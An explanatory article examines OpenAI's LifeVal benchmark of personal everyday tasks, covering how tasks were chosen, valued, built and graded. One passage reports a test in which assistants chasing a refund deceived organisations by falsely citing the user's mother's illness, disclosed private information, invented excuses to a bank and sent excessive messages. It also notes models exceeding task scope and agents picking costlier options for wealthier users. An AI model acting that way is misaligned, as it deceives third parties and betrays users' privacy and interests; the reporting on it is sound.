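# LifeVal, OpenAI's benchmark of everyday tasks: what it contains and how it is graded

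## What is LifeVal, and what is it meant to measure?

LifeVal is a benchmark for AI models: a fixed set of tasks, all scored by a common method so that models can be compared. OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, announced it on 2 November 2026. Its tasks come from private life, "from finding childcare to managing finances and government paperwork", in the words of OpenAI's *LifeVal* announcement, whereas many benchmarks use exam questions, programming problems or office work. Yang, Proehl and colleagues (2026) explain how they chose, built and graded the 169 tasks in the accompanying paper, *LifeVal*. The best-known result is the score of about 80% for GPT-6 Astra, a model that OpenAI released in September 2026. That score is an average of marks between 0 and 1, not the share of tasks that the model finished.

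*今天，OpenAI发布AGI新标准！价值1.7万亿美元，接管全球80亿人类* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, describes one LifeVal request from a parent who needs a full-time nanny for a daughter. The model has to search résumés for three candidates who know CPR and first aid, do not smoke, and fit a budget of 25 to 30 dollars an hour, so general advice on hiring a nanny would not meet the request.

### Basic terms

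The parent's written request is the *prompt*. A LifeVal *task* consists of the prompt, its background material, and the criteria for grading the result. Much of the background is *personal context*, which is information about the user that the model can consult: past chats, saved memories, and files such as medical results or a course schedule. The model works in an *environment*, a set of tools, sites, and files where OpenAI can observe the model's actions. Most of the sites are stand-ins for real ones, so submitting a form there changes only the test's records.

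An *agent* is a model that can use tools as well as write replies. It might open a browser, compare listings, fill in a form and save a document, choosing each step based on the result of the last. A *connector* lets a model read or act in another service, such as email or a calendar. An agent with a calendar connector could look up the parent's free afternoons before proposing interview times.

An *attempt* is one run of a model on one task. A *grader*, either a person or another model, scores the attempt against a *rubric*, a list of criteria that are each worth points. A rubric for the nanny request might give some points if every candidate knows first aid and others for staying within the hourly rate. In LifeVal, models grade the attempts, using rubrics written by the people who wrote the tasks.

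*Reasoning effort* is a setting that controls how much reasoning a model does before and while it acts. 박 (2026), in *OpenAI, 사람의 일상 과제를 대신 처리하는 능력을 재기 위한 LifeVal 벤치마크*, a Korean account of the announcement, lists the settings as low, medium, high and xhigh, plus max for GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra. The same model therefore has several LifeVal scores, and OpenAI's headline figure is the one at xhigh. The company's charts plot the score at each setting against the amount of text the model generated, the estimated waiting time and the estimated cost.

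### Why OpenAI built it

According to 박's report on the announcement, OpenAI wants to go beyond academic tests of knowledge and measure how far AI can help with people's decisions and daily responsibilities. A model that knows the rules of a food-benefit programme may still get a family's form wrong because it overlooked an income figure in an attached file. The newest models also have less and less room to improve on academic tests. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's launch page for the model of that name, counts FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems, among the tests on which the model has almost no room left to improve. The same page advertises the model for "time-consuming life tasks", with demonstrations that include searching for a pediatrician and an apartment.

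Yang and colleagues also argue that data on what people ask of an assistant lag behind what it can do, because people take time to adopt a new capability and do not ask for help that has never occurred to them. A benchmark can show what a model is able to do before many people have tried it, though not whether they would trust it with a bank account or a medical file. Yang and colleagues have in mind a "digital superassistant", their term for a highly capable agent that knows its user and has access to much of the user's digital life. The definition excludes physical work, so such an assistant could explain how to repair a washing machine but would not do the repair itself.

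There is also an economic argument for testing everyday tasks. Much of what LifeVal covers is what economists call household production, work that households do for themselves as a means to something else, such as arranging repairs, managing money, and dealing with doctors' offices and tax forms. Yang and colleagues cite research on eligible households that miss out on social benefits because of the paperwork and the effort of learning the rules, and reason that cheaper help could save time and money and widen access. LifeVal tests one part of that argument, whether a model can do the work. The gain to households would also depend on the price, who gets access, and whether people catch the model's mistakes.

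OpenAI used LifeVal internally before making it public. According to 박, the company tracked its models with the benchmark over the past year and used the results to decide what to improve, and it has also trained models specifically for browser use, computer use and connectors. Using a benchmark to guide development is ordinary practice, but models developed this way tend to improve most on what the benchmark contains. Only tasks from elsewhere could show how much of the gain carries over.

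### What a task must have

新智元 reported that every task must have high value, involve a lot of context, be personalized, and call for action as well as advice. Yang and colleagues list a fifth requirement, that a grader can score the result objectively, which strongly influences which parts of daily life the benchmark can include.

An activity has high value if people would pay a lot for help with it. OpenAI ranked activities using a consumer survey and used time-use studies only as a check, because the time an activity takes is a poor guide to its value. People spend far more of the year sleeping than preparing a tax return, but an assistant can do little to help them sleep. The high-value requirement excludes small conveniences, such as setting a timer, that people would pay little or nothing for.

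High context means that the model has to find necessary information in detailed personal data, long chat histories or several applications. This excludes the self-contained questions typical of academic tests. A request for a flight from Chicago to Geneva on 9 March with at most one stop would be self-contained. In the version that 新智元 quotes from the paper, the traveller also wants to use the credit-card points in an account, so the model has to check the account. However, chat histories may matter less than this definition suggests. When Yang and colleagues removed past conversations and memories, performance fell much less than when they removed the extra notes that the task writers had supplied.

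LifeVal's tasks are meant to be personal rather than generic, so the right result is the one that suits the person who wrote the request. *OpenAI 发布 LifeVal 基准* (杨, 2026), a Chinese news report, describes choosing a kindergarten based on one family's location, budget, commute and needs. A ranking of the best kindergartens in a city would not qualify, because it would be the same for everybody.

The tasks are also agentic. They involve using websites, checking accounts, filling in forms, making digital transactions and producing documents, which rules out any request that a paragraph of advice would satisfy. The action can be finding, reading and assembling information rather than making a purchase or booking, as in another request that 新智元 quotes. A person who was diagnosed with brain cancer 26 years ago is changing doctors and wants a single PDF that summarises their health information and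 visit records, and a list of questions for the next appointment.

Personalized answers seem hard to grade objectively because they depend on the user's taste. Yang and colleagues argue that enough personal context removes most of the ambiguity. "What should I have for dinner?" has no correct answer in general, but they say it becomes objectively answerable once the model has the user's preferences and recent meals. This claim goes a little too far, because several dinners would usually fit the same facts. A grader can use a rubric to check whether the chosen dinner contains nothing the user cannot eat, differs from last night's meal, and stays within the budget.

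The requirement therefore excludes tasks whose result depends on tastes the user hasn't recorded, which are common in private life. For example, two apartments may meet every condition on a user's list while only one feels like home. In LifeVal, "objective" means agreement with explicit criteria that one person wrote about their own case. OpenAI argues that only somebody with experience of the task knows which outcome is correct for them in the long run. This definition allows for the possibility that another person with the same prompt might want a different result.

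None of the five features is new by itself. Two older benchmarks, WebArena and OSWorld, test agents on websites and desktop computers. PrefEval tests whether a model remembers preferences over long artificial conversations, and Persona2Web gives agents invented users with invented browsing histories. According to Yang and colleagues, LifeVal is new in combining real ChatGPT histories with tasks that require action, and in having the same users write the rubrics. 新智元 called it the world's first benchmark of personalized agentic consumer tasks. Yang and colleagues conclude more modestly that it is the first benchmark OpenAI itself has built specifically for consumer tasks.

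### LifeVal beside GDPval

The LifeVal team removed work-related activities from its list because *GDPval*, a benchmark OpenAI published in September 2025, already covered them. *GDPval* has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to US GDP. Experts in each occupation create the tasks, and experts also compare finished outputs and state in writing which they prefer. The two projects share some staff, including Elizabeth Proehl and Tejal Patwardhan.

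LifeVal roughly covers unpaid activity, while GDPval covers paid work. Unpaid activity includes a great deal of labour, and the categories that guided Yang and colleagues include home schooling, looking after an adult, and volunteering. Searching for a job also belongs to LifeVal. Researchers can roughly estimate the value of paid work by multiplying wages by hours. People aren't paid for tasks such as choosing their own health insurance, so the LifeVal team had to ask them what help would be worth to them.

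### What OpenAI has released

The announcement included interactive charts, tables of results and example tasks. The version of the paper by Yang and colleagues is dated 5 November, but 新智元 described a 16-page paper on 4 November.

Early reports complained of gaps, some of which the paper fills. On 3 November 杨 noted that outsiders had no full task set, grading code, margins of error or reproducible leaderboard. The next day 박 found neither a task list nor a grading method in the announcement, and concluded that nobody outside OpenAI could reproduce the scores or compare other companies' models. In the paper, Yang and colleagues explain the grading procedure, name the grading model and give 95% confidence intervals for the results.

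The LifeVal paper lists its dataset of tasks, environments, rubrics and personal context among its main contributions, but it doesn't link to the dataset or the grading code. No release of either had been found by early December 2026. OpenAI shared more of *GDPval*, publishing 220 of its tasks, a sixth of the total, with their prompts and reference files, and setting up a public service for automated grading.

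LifeVal's material would be harder to publish than a set of office documents because it includes the ChatGPT histories of real people, who consented to share them. The task writers replaced identifying details with synthetic data and the chats were de-identified, but a long record of somebody's health, money and family is still more revealing. However, Yang and colleagues do not give privacy as a reason for withholding the tasks, and privacy would not explain why the grading code is unavailable. Outside researchers can study the method and the examples, but they cannot check the full set of rubrics for mistakes, rerun the benchmark or test another company's model on it. OpenAI has published results for five models, all of them its own.

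## How were the tasks chosen, and what do they cover?

OpenAI started from a list of what people do all day, asked Americans how much they would pay for an assistant's help with each activity, and planned its tasks in proportion to the answers. Yang and colleagues describe these steps in detail but say much less about how they got from this plan to the 169 tasks that the models attempted.

### Two records of how people spend their time

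The list comes mainly from the American Time Use Survey (ATUS), run by the US Bureau of Labor Statistics. *Studying Americans' Social Lives Using IPUMS ATUS Data* (Rinderknecht and Pastoor, 2026) explains that each respondent describes one 24-hour period in an interview, including what they did, where they were and who was with them. Respondents have recently completed the Current Population Survey, the government's monthly employment survey, so researchers can link a person's day to details of their household and income. The time-use data are nationally representative and go back to 2003, according to IPUMS's *ATUS-X*, the website of a project that prepares such data for research.

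The Bureau classifies the reported activities at several levels, from broad groups such as "consumer purchases" (Tier 1) to detailed activities such as "grocery shopping" (Tier 3). LifeVal's activity categories come from Tier 3.

The Multinational Time Use Study (MTUS) is a database of diary surveys, in which people record their activities over a day, recoded so that researchers can compare countries. It covers 25 countries, 18 of them in Europe. South Africa is the only African country and Peru the only Latin American one, and neither China nor India is included. Yang and colleagues used data on 7,700 people from ATUS and 8,782 from MTUS. The paper does not list which MTUS countries contributed data, but if all 25 did, the sample would average only about 350 people per country.

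The paper also gives conflicting dates for the ATUS data. The description of the method dates the data to 2024, but the list of limitations gives 2021 as the year the survey ended. The 2024 date is almost certainly correct, because the survey is still running and the paper cites its 2024 results. The 2021 date matches a separate ATUS module on well-being, which OpenAI used for a later check.

Yang and colleagues then combined travel to different kinds of places into one category, did the same for waiting and for watching different sports, and merged medical care for adults with medical care for children. They removed paid work, which *GDPval* covers, and the leftover categories that statisticians label "not elsewhere classified". They seem to have missed a few of these, since the published examples still include some homework and children's education activities with that label.

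Time diaries are a good source for such a list because they cover the whole day, including chores that people might not think to mention if asked where they wanted help. OpenAI still needed a survey to rank the activities, because the time people spend on an activity is a poor guide to its value.

### What OpenAI asked, and whom

To put a value on each activity, OpenAI asked respondents to imagine a perfect digital assistant. The assistant gives perfect advice, such as the best possible parenting tips for the user's family, and where possible carries out digital tasks, such as ordering clothes or completing an online tax return. It knows the user's preferences and makes no mistakes, but it cannot do physical work.

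Respondents then gave the most they "would have been willing to pay" for help with the activity over the whole of 2025, entering 0 if they would have paid nothing. The amount was for the assistance alone, so if the assistant ordered dinner, the respondent would still pay for the food. Each person valued up to 30 activities, which OpenAI selected at random. According to 박, OpenAI asked several questions about how much people wanted help with each activity, but the paper gives the wording of only this one.

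Sources differ on how many people took the survey. 박 and 杨, who both describe OpenAI's announcement, give 3,995 respondents, while the paper's abstract gives "over 3,800". According to the paper, exactly 3,837 people completed the survey. The other 158 may have started it without finishing, but OpenAI has not explained the difference.

OpenAI kept only the respondents who correctly answered all five screening questions, which tested whether they understood what the assistant could do and whether they were paying attention. Of the 3,837 people who completed the survey, 1,826 passed, so all the dollar estimates come from fewer than half of them.

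Strict screening makes sense because someone who thinks the assistant can mow the lawn will give a misleading price for help with the lawn. However, Yang and colleagues call the sample demographically representative because they recruited people to match the US population by age, gender, ethnicity and income, and they did the screening afterwards. People who pass comprehension questions about AI may be better educated or more interested in the technology than those who fail. The paper does not compare the two groups or explain whether OpenAI reweighted the remaining answers to match the population.

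The number of answers per activity is also modest. If all 1,826 people had valued 30 activities each, they would have given 54,780 answers, or about 370 for each of the 148 categories OpenAI used. The real average must be somewhat lower, because the survey also included activities that OpenAI later dropped.

With a few hundred answers, one enormous answer can distort an average. OpenAI therefore used a *winsorized mean*, an average that caps extreme values. For each activity, it lowered every answer above the 95th percentile, the amount that 95% of answers do not exceed, to that amount. For example, if the 95th percentile for meal planning were $500, an answer of $10,000 would count as $500. The average included zeros but excluded blank answers.

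### From prices to tasks

OpenAI next allocated a target of 800 tasks among the activities by dividing each activity's average price by the total for all eligible activities, multiplying by 800, and rounding down. The averages that the paper reports add up to about $6,360 per respondent. If that is the total, an activity worth $100 a year has a 1.57% share, or 12.6 tasks, which rounds down to 12. An activity worth $7 gets 0.9 of a task, which rounds down to zero.

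An activity category therefore had to amount to about $8 per person per year to be included. After rounding, 148 categories had at least one task each, for a total of 702 tasks.

The benchmark has 169 tasks, according to both the paper and 박's account of the announcement. 新智元 reported that OpenAI had selected 148 tasks, but 148 is the number of activity categories in the plan.

The plan called for 702 tasks, but the benchmark has 169. Yang and colleagues do not explain the reduction, and they have not published the number of tasks in each category. If each of the 148 categories kept one task, only 21 tasks would be left to reflect the differences in value between categories. If OpenAI kept the planned proportions, many of the smaller categories would have no task. The abstract describes LifeVal as covering tasks worth $1.7 trillion "across 148 consumer task categories", but the published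 figures establish this only for the plan.

### What $1.7 trillion means

The $1.7 trillion is an estimate of what US consumers would pay in a year for the perfect assistant's help with all 148 categories. 新智元's headline sets it beside the world's eight billion people, but the estimate covers only the United States. The paper breaks it down into 14 broad groups:

| Activity group | Average per respondent, per year | US total, per year | Share of US total |
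|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Household activities and services | $1,812 | $505 billion | 28.9% |
| Caring for and helping others | $1,289 | $329 billion | 18.8% |
| Personal care | $856 | $239 billion | 13.7% |
| Education | $654 | $190 billion | 10.9% |
| Volunteer activities | $386 | $100 billion | 5.7% |
| Consumer purchases | $267 | $81 billion | 4.6% |
| Socializing, relaxing and leisure | $282 | $77 billion | 4.4% |
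| Telephone calls | $234 | $64 billion | 3.7% |
| Professional and personal care services | $160 | $47 billion | 2.7% |
| Government services and civic obligations | $159 | $46 billion | 2.6% |
| Sports, exercise and recreation | $136 | $35 billion | 2.0% |
| Traveling | $104 | $28 billion | 1.6% |
| Eating and drinking | $13 | $3 billion | 0.2% |
| Religious and spiritual activities | $9 | $2 billion | 0.1% |

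Some of the labels are misleading. "Personal care" includes banking and buying or selling real estate, and "professional and personal care services" includes looking for a job.

The United States has roughly 270 million adults, so $1.7 trillion comes to about $6,300 per adult per year, or $525 a month. This is close to the $6,360 sum of the respondents' averages. The total is large because it covers 148 categories, but the average is only about $43 per category per year, a plausible amount for help with a tax return or a search for childcare.

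The average category is worth about $12 billion a year nationwide. Each of the 169 tasks is only one example of an activity, such as one family's kindergarten search, so dividing the total by 169, which gives about $10 billion, does not give the value of a single task.

The paper leaves out a step in its calculation of the US totals. Dividing the US total by the average per respondent should give the same number of people in every row, but it gives about 255 million for caring and about 303 million for consumer purchases, a gap too large to come from rounding. OpenAI may have weighted the answers of different groups when it scaled them up to the whole country, but the paper does not describe how. The effect on the overall total appears to be small.

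Adding the amounts together is more questionable. Respondents priced each activity separately and did not have to fit the prices into one budget. A person might sincerely offer $200 for help with money and $200 for help with home repairs, yet refuse to pay $6,360 a year for everything. Each respondent valued at most 30 activities, so nobody saw the full list.

Some of the activities also overlap. Phone calls to household service providers are in the telephone group, while using home repair services is in the household group, although the call and the repair may be parts of the same job. The total depends, too, on how finely the classification divides activities. Volunteering is split into separate activities for computer use, phone calls, teaching and more, and respondents could name a price for each. This may be why help with volunteering was valued more highly than help with shopping, which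 is otherwise hard to believe.

The survey can also count the same need twice within a household. If two parents would each pay $100 for help finding a kindergarten, the survey counts $200, though the family needs only one search. Spread across the country's roughly 130 million households, $1.7 trillion is about $13,000 each.

Finally, the estimated price is for an assistant that never makes mistakes. People might pay far less for one that sometimes gets a benefits form wrong, since they would have to check its work. Even for a perfect assistant, the estimate doesn't forecast revenue, because willingness to pay is the most a customer would pay, and competition usually keeps prices below that. People also tend to name higher prices in surveys than they pay in shops, because they don't have to spend the money when they answer.

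Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the estimates depend on self-reporting, the wording of the survey, and how well people can imagine such an assistant. They compared their ranking of activities with household spending, the wages of related occupations, and the emotions people report during each activity. For "using legal services", for instance, they looked at spending on legal fees and lawyers' pay. The match was moderate, with the outside measures accounting for roughly 40% of the variation (an R² of about 0.4).

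They take this as evidence that willingness to pay captures something the other measures miss. They point out that managing money well can matter a lot to a family that spends almost nothing on financial services, and that wages reflect the labour market as well as a service's value to consumers. Both explanations are reasonable, but careless or confused answers would also weaken the match, and the comparison cannot separate these possible causes.

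The survey is more convincing as a rough ranking, which is how OpenAI used it when planning the tasks. The problems with the total would have to affect some groups much more than others to reverse the large differences, such as the one between household administration and sport. Small differences between neighbouring groups mean little, especially where one group contains more separate activities than the other.

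### The domains and their examples

The paper and the announcement group the tasks into seven areas: caregiving, health, education, household administration, personal finance, shopping, and government services. These areas do not exactly match the survey's groups. OpenAI has not published how many tasks are in each area or which area each of its examples belongs to, so the domains in this table are based on the subject of each request.

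| Request | Domain | Expected product | Described by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose a kindergarten after a move | Caregiving, education | A suitable kindergarten, and enrolment there | 杨 |
| Hire a full-time nanny | Caregiving | Three candidates chosen from résumés | 新智元 |
| Plan meals for a parent with diabetes | Health, caregiving | A plan for meals and care | 杨, 新智元 |
| Prepare for a first visit to a new doctor | Health | A PDF medical summary and a list of questions | 新智元 |
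| Review LSAT answers | Education | Probably corrections and advice | 박 |
| Find a home in Luzerne County, Pennsylvania | Household administration | Probably a shortlist of homes | 박 |
| Fly from Chicago to Geneva using card points | Personal finance, travel | Suitable flights that the points can pay for | 新智元 |
| Buy groceries on a budget | Shopping | A selection of groceries within the budget | 杨 |
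| Book tickets for a show in Ann Arbor, Michigan | Shopping, leisure | Probably a booking | 박 |
| Apply for food assistance in Texas | Government services | A completed application | 박 |
| Organize volunteers before a flood | Volunteering | Probably a plan of who does what | 杨, 新智元 |

**Caregiving.** A digital assistant can do only part of the work of caring for someone, which in the published examples is mostly finding and choosing options. In the nanny request, the parent still has to interview the candidates and decide whom to trust with a child. The kindergarten request goes further, because 杨 describes enrolling the child as well as choosing the school.

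**Health.** Both published health tasks involve preparing for care that people will provide. One is a medical summary for a doctor to read, and the other is a plan for meals that somebody will cook for a parent with diabetes. Errors could do harm, for example if the summary omitted a drug allergy or the meal plan ignored a medicine the parent takes. 杨 describes the diabetes task as a plan for diet and care, but 新智元 mentions only meals, so it is unclear how much medical judgement the task requires.

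**Education.** Besides the LSAT review, at least one task appears to be about university administration. The paper reproduces a model's search of a user's files and past conversations for terms such as "graduate assistant", "student loan", "dissertation credits" and "registration". The user was evidently a graduate student with a question about enrolment, and a wrong answer might affect their funding. To help, the model would have to apply the university's rules to that student's record.

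**Household administration** is probably the largest area, since household activities and services account for 29% of the estimated value. It includes arranging repairs and improvements. OpenAI looked for task writers through blogs and social media to cover unusual subjects. Yang and colleagues give mold removal and adding a second small dwelling to a property as examples. The home search in Luzerne County has a more common subject.

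**Personal finance.** Survey respondents valued financial management separately from banking. Neither has a published example that is only about money. The closest is the flight request, which involves card points. Yang and colleagues also mention tax preparation and choosing health insurance, but do not say how many of the 169 tasks cover either.

**Shopping.** Shopping tasks, such as buying groceries on a budget or tickets for a show, make up less than 5% of the estimated value, although shopping is one of the most familiar uses of a digital assistant. The share is probably low because people already find it fairly easy to shop online and would not pay much for help.

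**Government services.** The Texas request is for the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), which helps people on low incomes buy food. Vals AI's *Public Benefits Bench* (2026), a test of how well models handle questions about benefits, describes SNAP as the country's largest nutrition programme, distributing about $95 billion in the 2025 fiscal year. The federal government funds SNAP, but counties run it in ten states and state governments run it in the rest, so the rules differ by location.

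A correct answer in one state can therefore be wrong in another. Propel's *Building a SNAP LLM eval part 3 testing nuanced capabilities* includes a question about whether a person with $10,000 in the bank could be eligible. In California the answer is yes, because most applicants there face no limit on savings, but in Texas every applicant does. When Propel tried the California question on models that are now old, OpenAI's either got it wrong or refused to answer. A model that completes LifeVal's Texas application correctly might still make mistakes on another state's form.

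The flood request does not fit any of the seven areas, although volunteering was the fifth most valuable group in the survey. The benchmark evidently includes some subjects outside those areas.

### What the selection favours

The tasks have a strong American bias. OpenAI ran its survey in English and focused on the United States, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge that it may under-represent tasks common elsewhere. The international time-use data do little to correct this, because the final categories come from the American classification and the prices from American respondents. Several of the published tasks depend on US institutions, such as SNAP and the LSAT. 박 notes that the announcement gives no reason to expect the same scores in Korean or with Korean public services. Shopping and meal planning tasks may carry over better to other countries, but only tests there could confirm it.

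Using prices to rank activities also favours people with money. A wealthy respondent can offer $1,000 for help with a home renovation, while a family that qualifies for food assistance may have almost nothing to offer for help with the application, even if a mistake would leave them short of food. Government services and civic obligations account for only 2.6% of the estimated value, or about four of the 169 tasks if the final benchmark kept the plan's proportions. Such a small share fits poorly with the paper's argument that AI could help low-income households claim the benefits they are missing. OpenAI could have reduced the problem by also asking how much difficulty each activity causes, or by giving more weight to poorer respondents' answers.

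LifeVal includes only tasks a model can do on a screen, so some category names are broader than the tasks they cover. "Looking after an adult" mostly means washing, feeding, lifting and keeping company, but the tasks in that category can only be things like finding a carer or comparing care homes. A high score on caregiving tasks would therefore be weak evidence of how much of a carer's work AI could take over.

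Yang and colleagues acknowledge that new kinds of chores may be missing, because a classification built for time diaries changes slowly. For example, recovering a hacked account or cancelling forgotten subscriptions might not have its own category.

OpenAI narrowed the range further by requiring writers to have done the task several times in their own lives and to have lived with the results for more than a year. This makes it harder to include tasks that most people do only once, such as settling a parent's estate, which are often the ones they most need help with. Reviewers also checked that each task was difficult enough, so the benchmark probably contains fewer easy requests than ordinary users would send an assistant.

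## How is a task put together?

The person who writes a LifeVal task is also the user in it, and supplies the request, the background and the criteria after living with the outcome for more than a year. For example, a parent who chose a kindergarten two years ago knows that the drive across town matters more than the playground, which a parent choosing for the first time may not realise, and can reward a model for taking the drive into account.

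The prompt writers already know how things turned out. This hindsight should improve the criteria, but it makes the prompts less typical, because first-time users are probably vaguer and some ask for the wrong thing.

### The written request

Three prompts that 新智元 published in Chinese translation differ widely in how much information they leave out. Each is only two or three sentences long, although the outlet may have shortened them. A parent looking for a nanny lists most of the conditions a candidate must meet, but not the daughter's age, the family's address or the working hours. A brain cancer survivor asks for one PDF and a list of questions but provides almost none of the content. The model has to find the treatments, scans and current medicines in the user's records, then decide which parts of a 26-year history a new doctor needs. A traveller requesting a flight gives nearly all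 the details except what is in their card account.

Financial tasks leave even more for the model to look up. According to 杨, the model must weigh bills, income and risk, and few people would type all of that into a request.

When a request is incomplete, an assistant can look up the missing fact, ask the user, or guess. LifeVal's writers supply enough background to make the result gradable, which favours looking things up. This suits automatic grading but probably makes the benchmark a weaker test of whether a model knows when to stop and ask. In the nanny search, for instance, a good human assistant would want to ask the user whether a candidate at $31 an hour was worth considering.

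### Whose chats and files are they?

Yang and colleagues used real ChatGPT histories from people who agreed to share them, with identifying details removed or replaced. 新智元 wrote that LifeVal connects directly to users' real ChatGPT conversations and memories, which could give the impression that OpenAI opened ordinary customers' accounts.

A task can draw on three kinds of personal context: past conversations, memories, and extra notes and files that the writer adds for that task. The first two are normal parts of ChatGPT. *Dreaming*, OpenAI's June 2026 post about ChatGPT's memory, explains that "saved memories", introduced in April 2024, were short notes that ChatGPT made during a conversation, usually after a strong cue such as "remember I'm traveling to Singapore in July". These notes missed a lot and went out of date. Since April 2025, a background process that OpenAI calls dreaming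 has also compiled a summary from past chats. The 2026 version revises entries as time passes, so a planned trip to Singapore is later recorded as a past one.

A memory can therefore be a fact the user stated or a conclusion that software drew from many chats, and either can be wrong. Axios' *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal* (2026) describes a "memory sources" control that shows some of the context behind an answer, and users can delete or correct outdated memories. During a benchmark attempt, probably nobody will make these corrections, so the model has to account for outdated memories itself, such as a note about a toddler who is now six.

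The main advantage of real histories over invented ones is that they already contain this kind of clutter. Researchers outside the AI companies rarely have access to real histories. *PersonaBench*, an academic test of how well models understand personal information, uses synthetic profiles and documents for that reason. Invented data are easier to publish, but their designers have to think of every contradiction and irrelevant remark that a real person would produce by accident. OpenAI owns ChatGPT, so it could ask people for their real histories. Few outside groups could build a comparable set.

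Edits to the records have to be consistent across the whole task. For example, if a writer replaces a home address with an invented one, the new address has to match in every chat, file and map. Otherwise a kindergarten ten minutes from the family in one document may be an hour away in another, and the model may lose points for an error in the data.

De-identification also has limits, since removing a name does little to hide someone whose chats mention a rare illness, a small town and an unusual job. Consent is incomplete too, because conversations about private life often mention other people. Someone who shares chats about a parent's diabetes has consented, but the parent may not have. Synthetic details reduce the risk to both people, and keeping the dataset private reduces it further.

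### The tools and websites

新智元 calls LifeVal's setting a "reinforcement learning environment". Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding good results. An environment built for it changes in response to the model's actions and returns a score at the end. The same design works for testing, so the term does not by itself show that OpenAI trained its models on these tasks.

In browser use, the agent reads a web page or a screenshot, clicks or types, and receives the changed page, repeating these steps until it decides it has finished. Computer use extends this loop to other programs on a desktop. With a connector, the agent usually doesn't need a screen, because it sends a structured request, such as one for all calendar events on Thursday, and gets the data back directly. 新智元 mentions logging in to sites, filtering information, filling in forms and producing PDF reports. Since OpenAI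 has not released the environments, outsiders cannot tell which tools the agent has in each task.

新智元 writes that a grader checks whether the model really bought a ticket or only pretended to. Most of the sites are stand-ins, though, and buying a ticket on one can only mean that an order appears in its records.

Real transactions would hardly be possible because each task is repeated so many times. OpenAI's charts cover up to 22 combinations of model and reasoning setting, and each combination attempts a task several times. With just two attempts each, 22 combinations would submit 44 applications for food assistance for the same Texas family. Stand-ins also keep the test the same from month to month, whereas real nannies and apartments become unavailable.

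Using stand-ins for real sites and offices makes the tasks somewhat less realistic. Real sites change their layout, send codes to the user's phone, and sometimes refuse automated visitors. Offices may take a week to answer and then ask for another document. How well a LifeVal score predicts success on the open internet depends partly on how much of this the stand-ins reproduce, and OpenAI has not published enough to judge how much they do.

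Another design lets assistants work with real information without real consequences. Vals AI's *How Far Will AI Assistants Go for a Refund They Can't Get?* (2026) describes a test in which six assistants tried to recover £350 for a train ticket after the 28-day claim period had ended. The assistants could read the live web and email, but the testers intercepted every outgoing message, and simulated recipients replied.

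The results show why somebody has to intercept the messages. In 15 simulated days, Grok 4.7 sent 187 of them, including 50 to the office of one member of parliament. Fable 5.1 told five organisations that the user's mother was ill and falsely blamed the illness for the late claim. When a bank wanted to check the user's identity, Gemini 3.8 Flash invented reasons why she could not complete the check. Vals AI had deliberately set an impossible goal, which may provoke worse behaviour than a request for a shortlist of apartments. But any test with personal context should cover the risk that Fable 5.1 illustrates, where an assistant has legitimate access to private information and uses it in a way the user might never have allowed. Checking only the final form or booking would miss this, so a benchmark also has to record what the agent disclosed along the way.

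Newer models may overstep less often. OpenAI's launch page for GPT-6 Astra describes a test of whether models exceed a task's intended scope when the task is difficult or impossible. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases when it ran without its production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra in none. This was a separate test and does not show how carefully either model handles a user's medical history.

### What the reviewers checked

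新智元 reports that human experts did at least three rounds of cross-review, but does not explain what each round added. The difficulty check that Yang and colleagues describe was a review of the tasks themselves. 新智元's article could be read as saying that people checked the models' answers, because it mentions the rounds right after the automated graders, in a passage about preventing cheating.

Review by other people is particularly useful because someone describing their own family can easily leave out a fact that seems obvious, then penalise the model for not knowing it. A second reader can notice, for example, that the criteria depend on the child's nut allergy but nothing in the files mentions it. A reviewer is less able to judge whether the chosen kindergarten was right for the family, because LifeVal treats the writer as the authority on that.

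Checking for difficulty can also affect the scores, depending on how the reviewers did it. If they judged how hard each task would be for a person, comparisons between models should change little. If they kept tasks that a particular model had failed, the benchmark would overrepresent that model's weaknesses, and the model would score worse relative to its successors than it would on an ordinary sample of requests.

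### The flight from Chicago to Geneva

The flight request shows how the parts fit together. 新智元 quotes the prompt but not the files behind it, so every row of this table after the first is inferred from what such a search normally requires.

| What the model needs | Where it would find it |
|---|---|
| Chicago to Geneva, leaving on 9 March, at most one stop, paying with card points | The prompt |
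| Which card the user has, and how many points | The user's account |
| Preferred airlines, seats and departure times | Past chats, memories or notes, if the user ever mentioned them |
| Flights, connections and prices | Airline and travel sites |
| Which airlines accept the card's points, and at what rate | The card issuer's site |
| Whether the points are enough | The model's own calculation |

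Finding a flight that meets the requirements in the first row is easy, but deciding how to spend the points is harder because there are often two ways to use them. Suppose the account holds 60,000 points. The card issuer might accept them at one cent each, so a $600 ticket would use them all. An airline partner might offer a seat for 45,000 points plus $80 in taxes, which would leave the traveller with 15,000 points. Which option is better depends on the user, and an earlier remark to ChatGPT about saving points for a summer holiday could decide it.

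The sources can also conflict. An old chat might mention 90,000 points when the account now shows 60,000, and the model should use the account's figure. It should also not transfer points before the user has chosen a flight. The user asked it only to find flights, and transfers from a card to an airline are usually irreversible, so an early transfer could do real damage outside the test.

Airlines don't sell seats for past dates, so after 9 March the task works only with saved or simulated flights, or with a later date in the prompt.

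Personal context can also lead an agent to choose a worse flight. *Et Tu, Brute?* (Mireshghallah, 2026) reports 325,000 experiments in which 13 agents chose flights, health insurance or graduate programmes for users with different personal profiles. Eight of them systematically picked more expensive options for wealthier users when the requests were identical. Some did so even when the user had asked for the cheapest option. Agents could also infer wealth from emails unrelated to the purchase.

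Hiding financial information from the agents largely removed the difference. That would not work for the Geneva flight, because the model must see the card account to do the task. A grader could still catch the problem if the writer had included a criterion about unnecessary expense. Checking only that the points cover the fare would not be enough, since a rich user may have enough points for a needlessly expensive flight.

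### What happened when OpenAI removed context

The models' scores fell far more when Yang and colleagues removed the writers' extra notes than when they removed past chats and memories. 新智元, which places the experiment in Appendix B of the paper, calls the drop without the notes cliff-like but gives no figures.

The outlet concludes that models are still somewhat forgetful and poor at finding one crucial detail among tens of thousands of past messages, such as a flight preference mentioned three years ago. This may be true, but the experiment does not show it. The fall after the notes were removed would support that conclusion only if the model could have found the same facts in the chat history. If the facts were only in the notes, the model could not have completed the task properly without them, however good its memory was.

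In a made-up example, a task has ten equally weighted criteria. Six depend on facts that appear only in the writer's notes, one depends on a fact in an old chat, and three need no personal information. A model that finds every available fact scores 100% with all the material, 90% without the chats and 40% without the notes, so the missing material accounts for the entire drop in each case.

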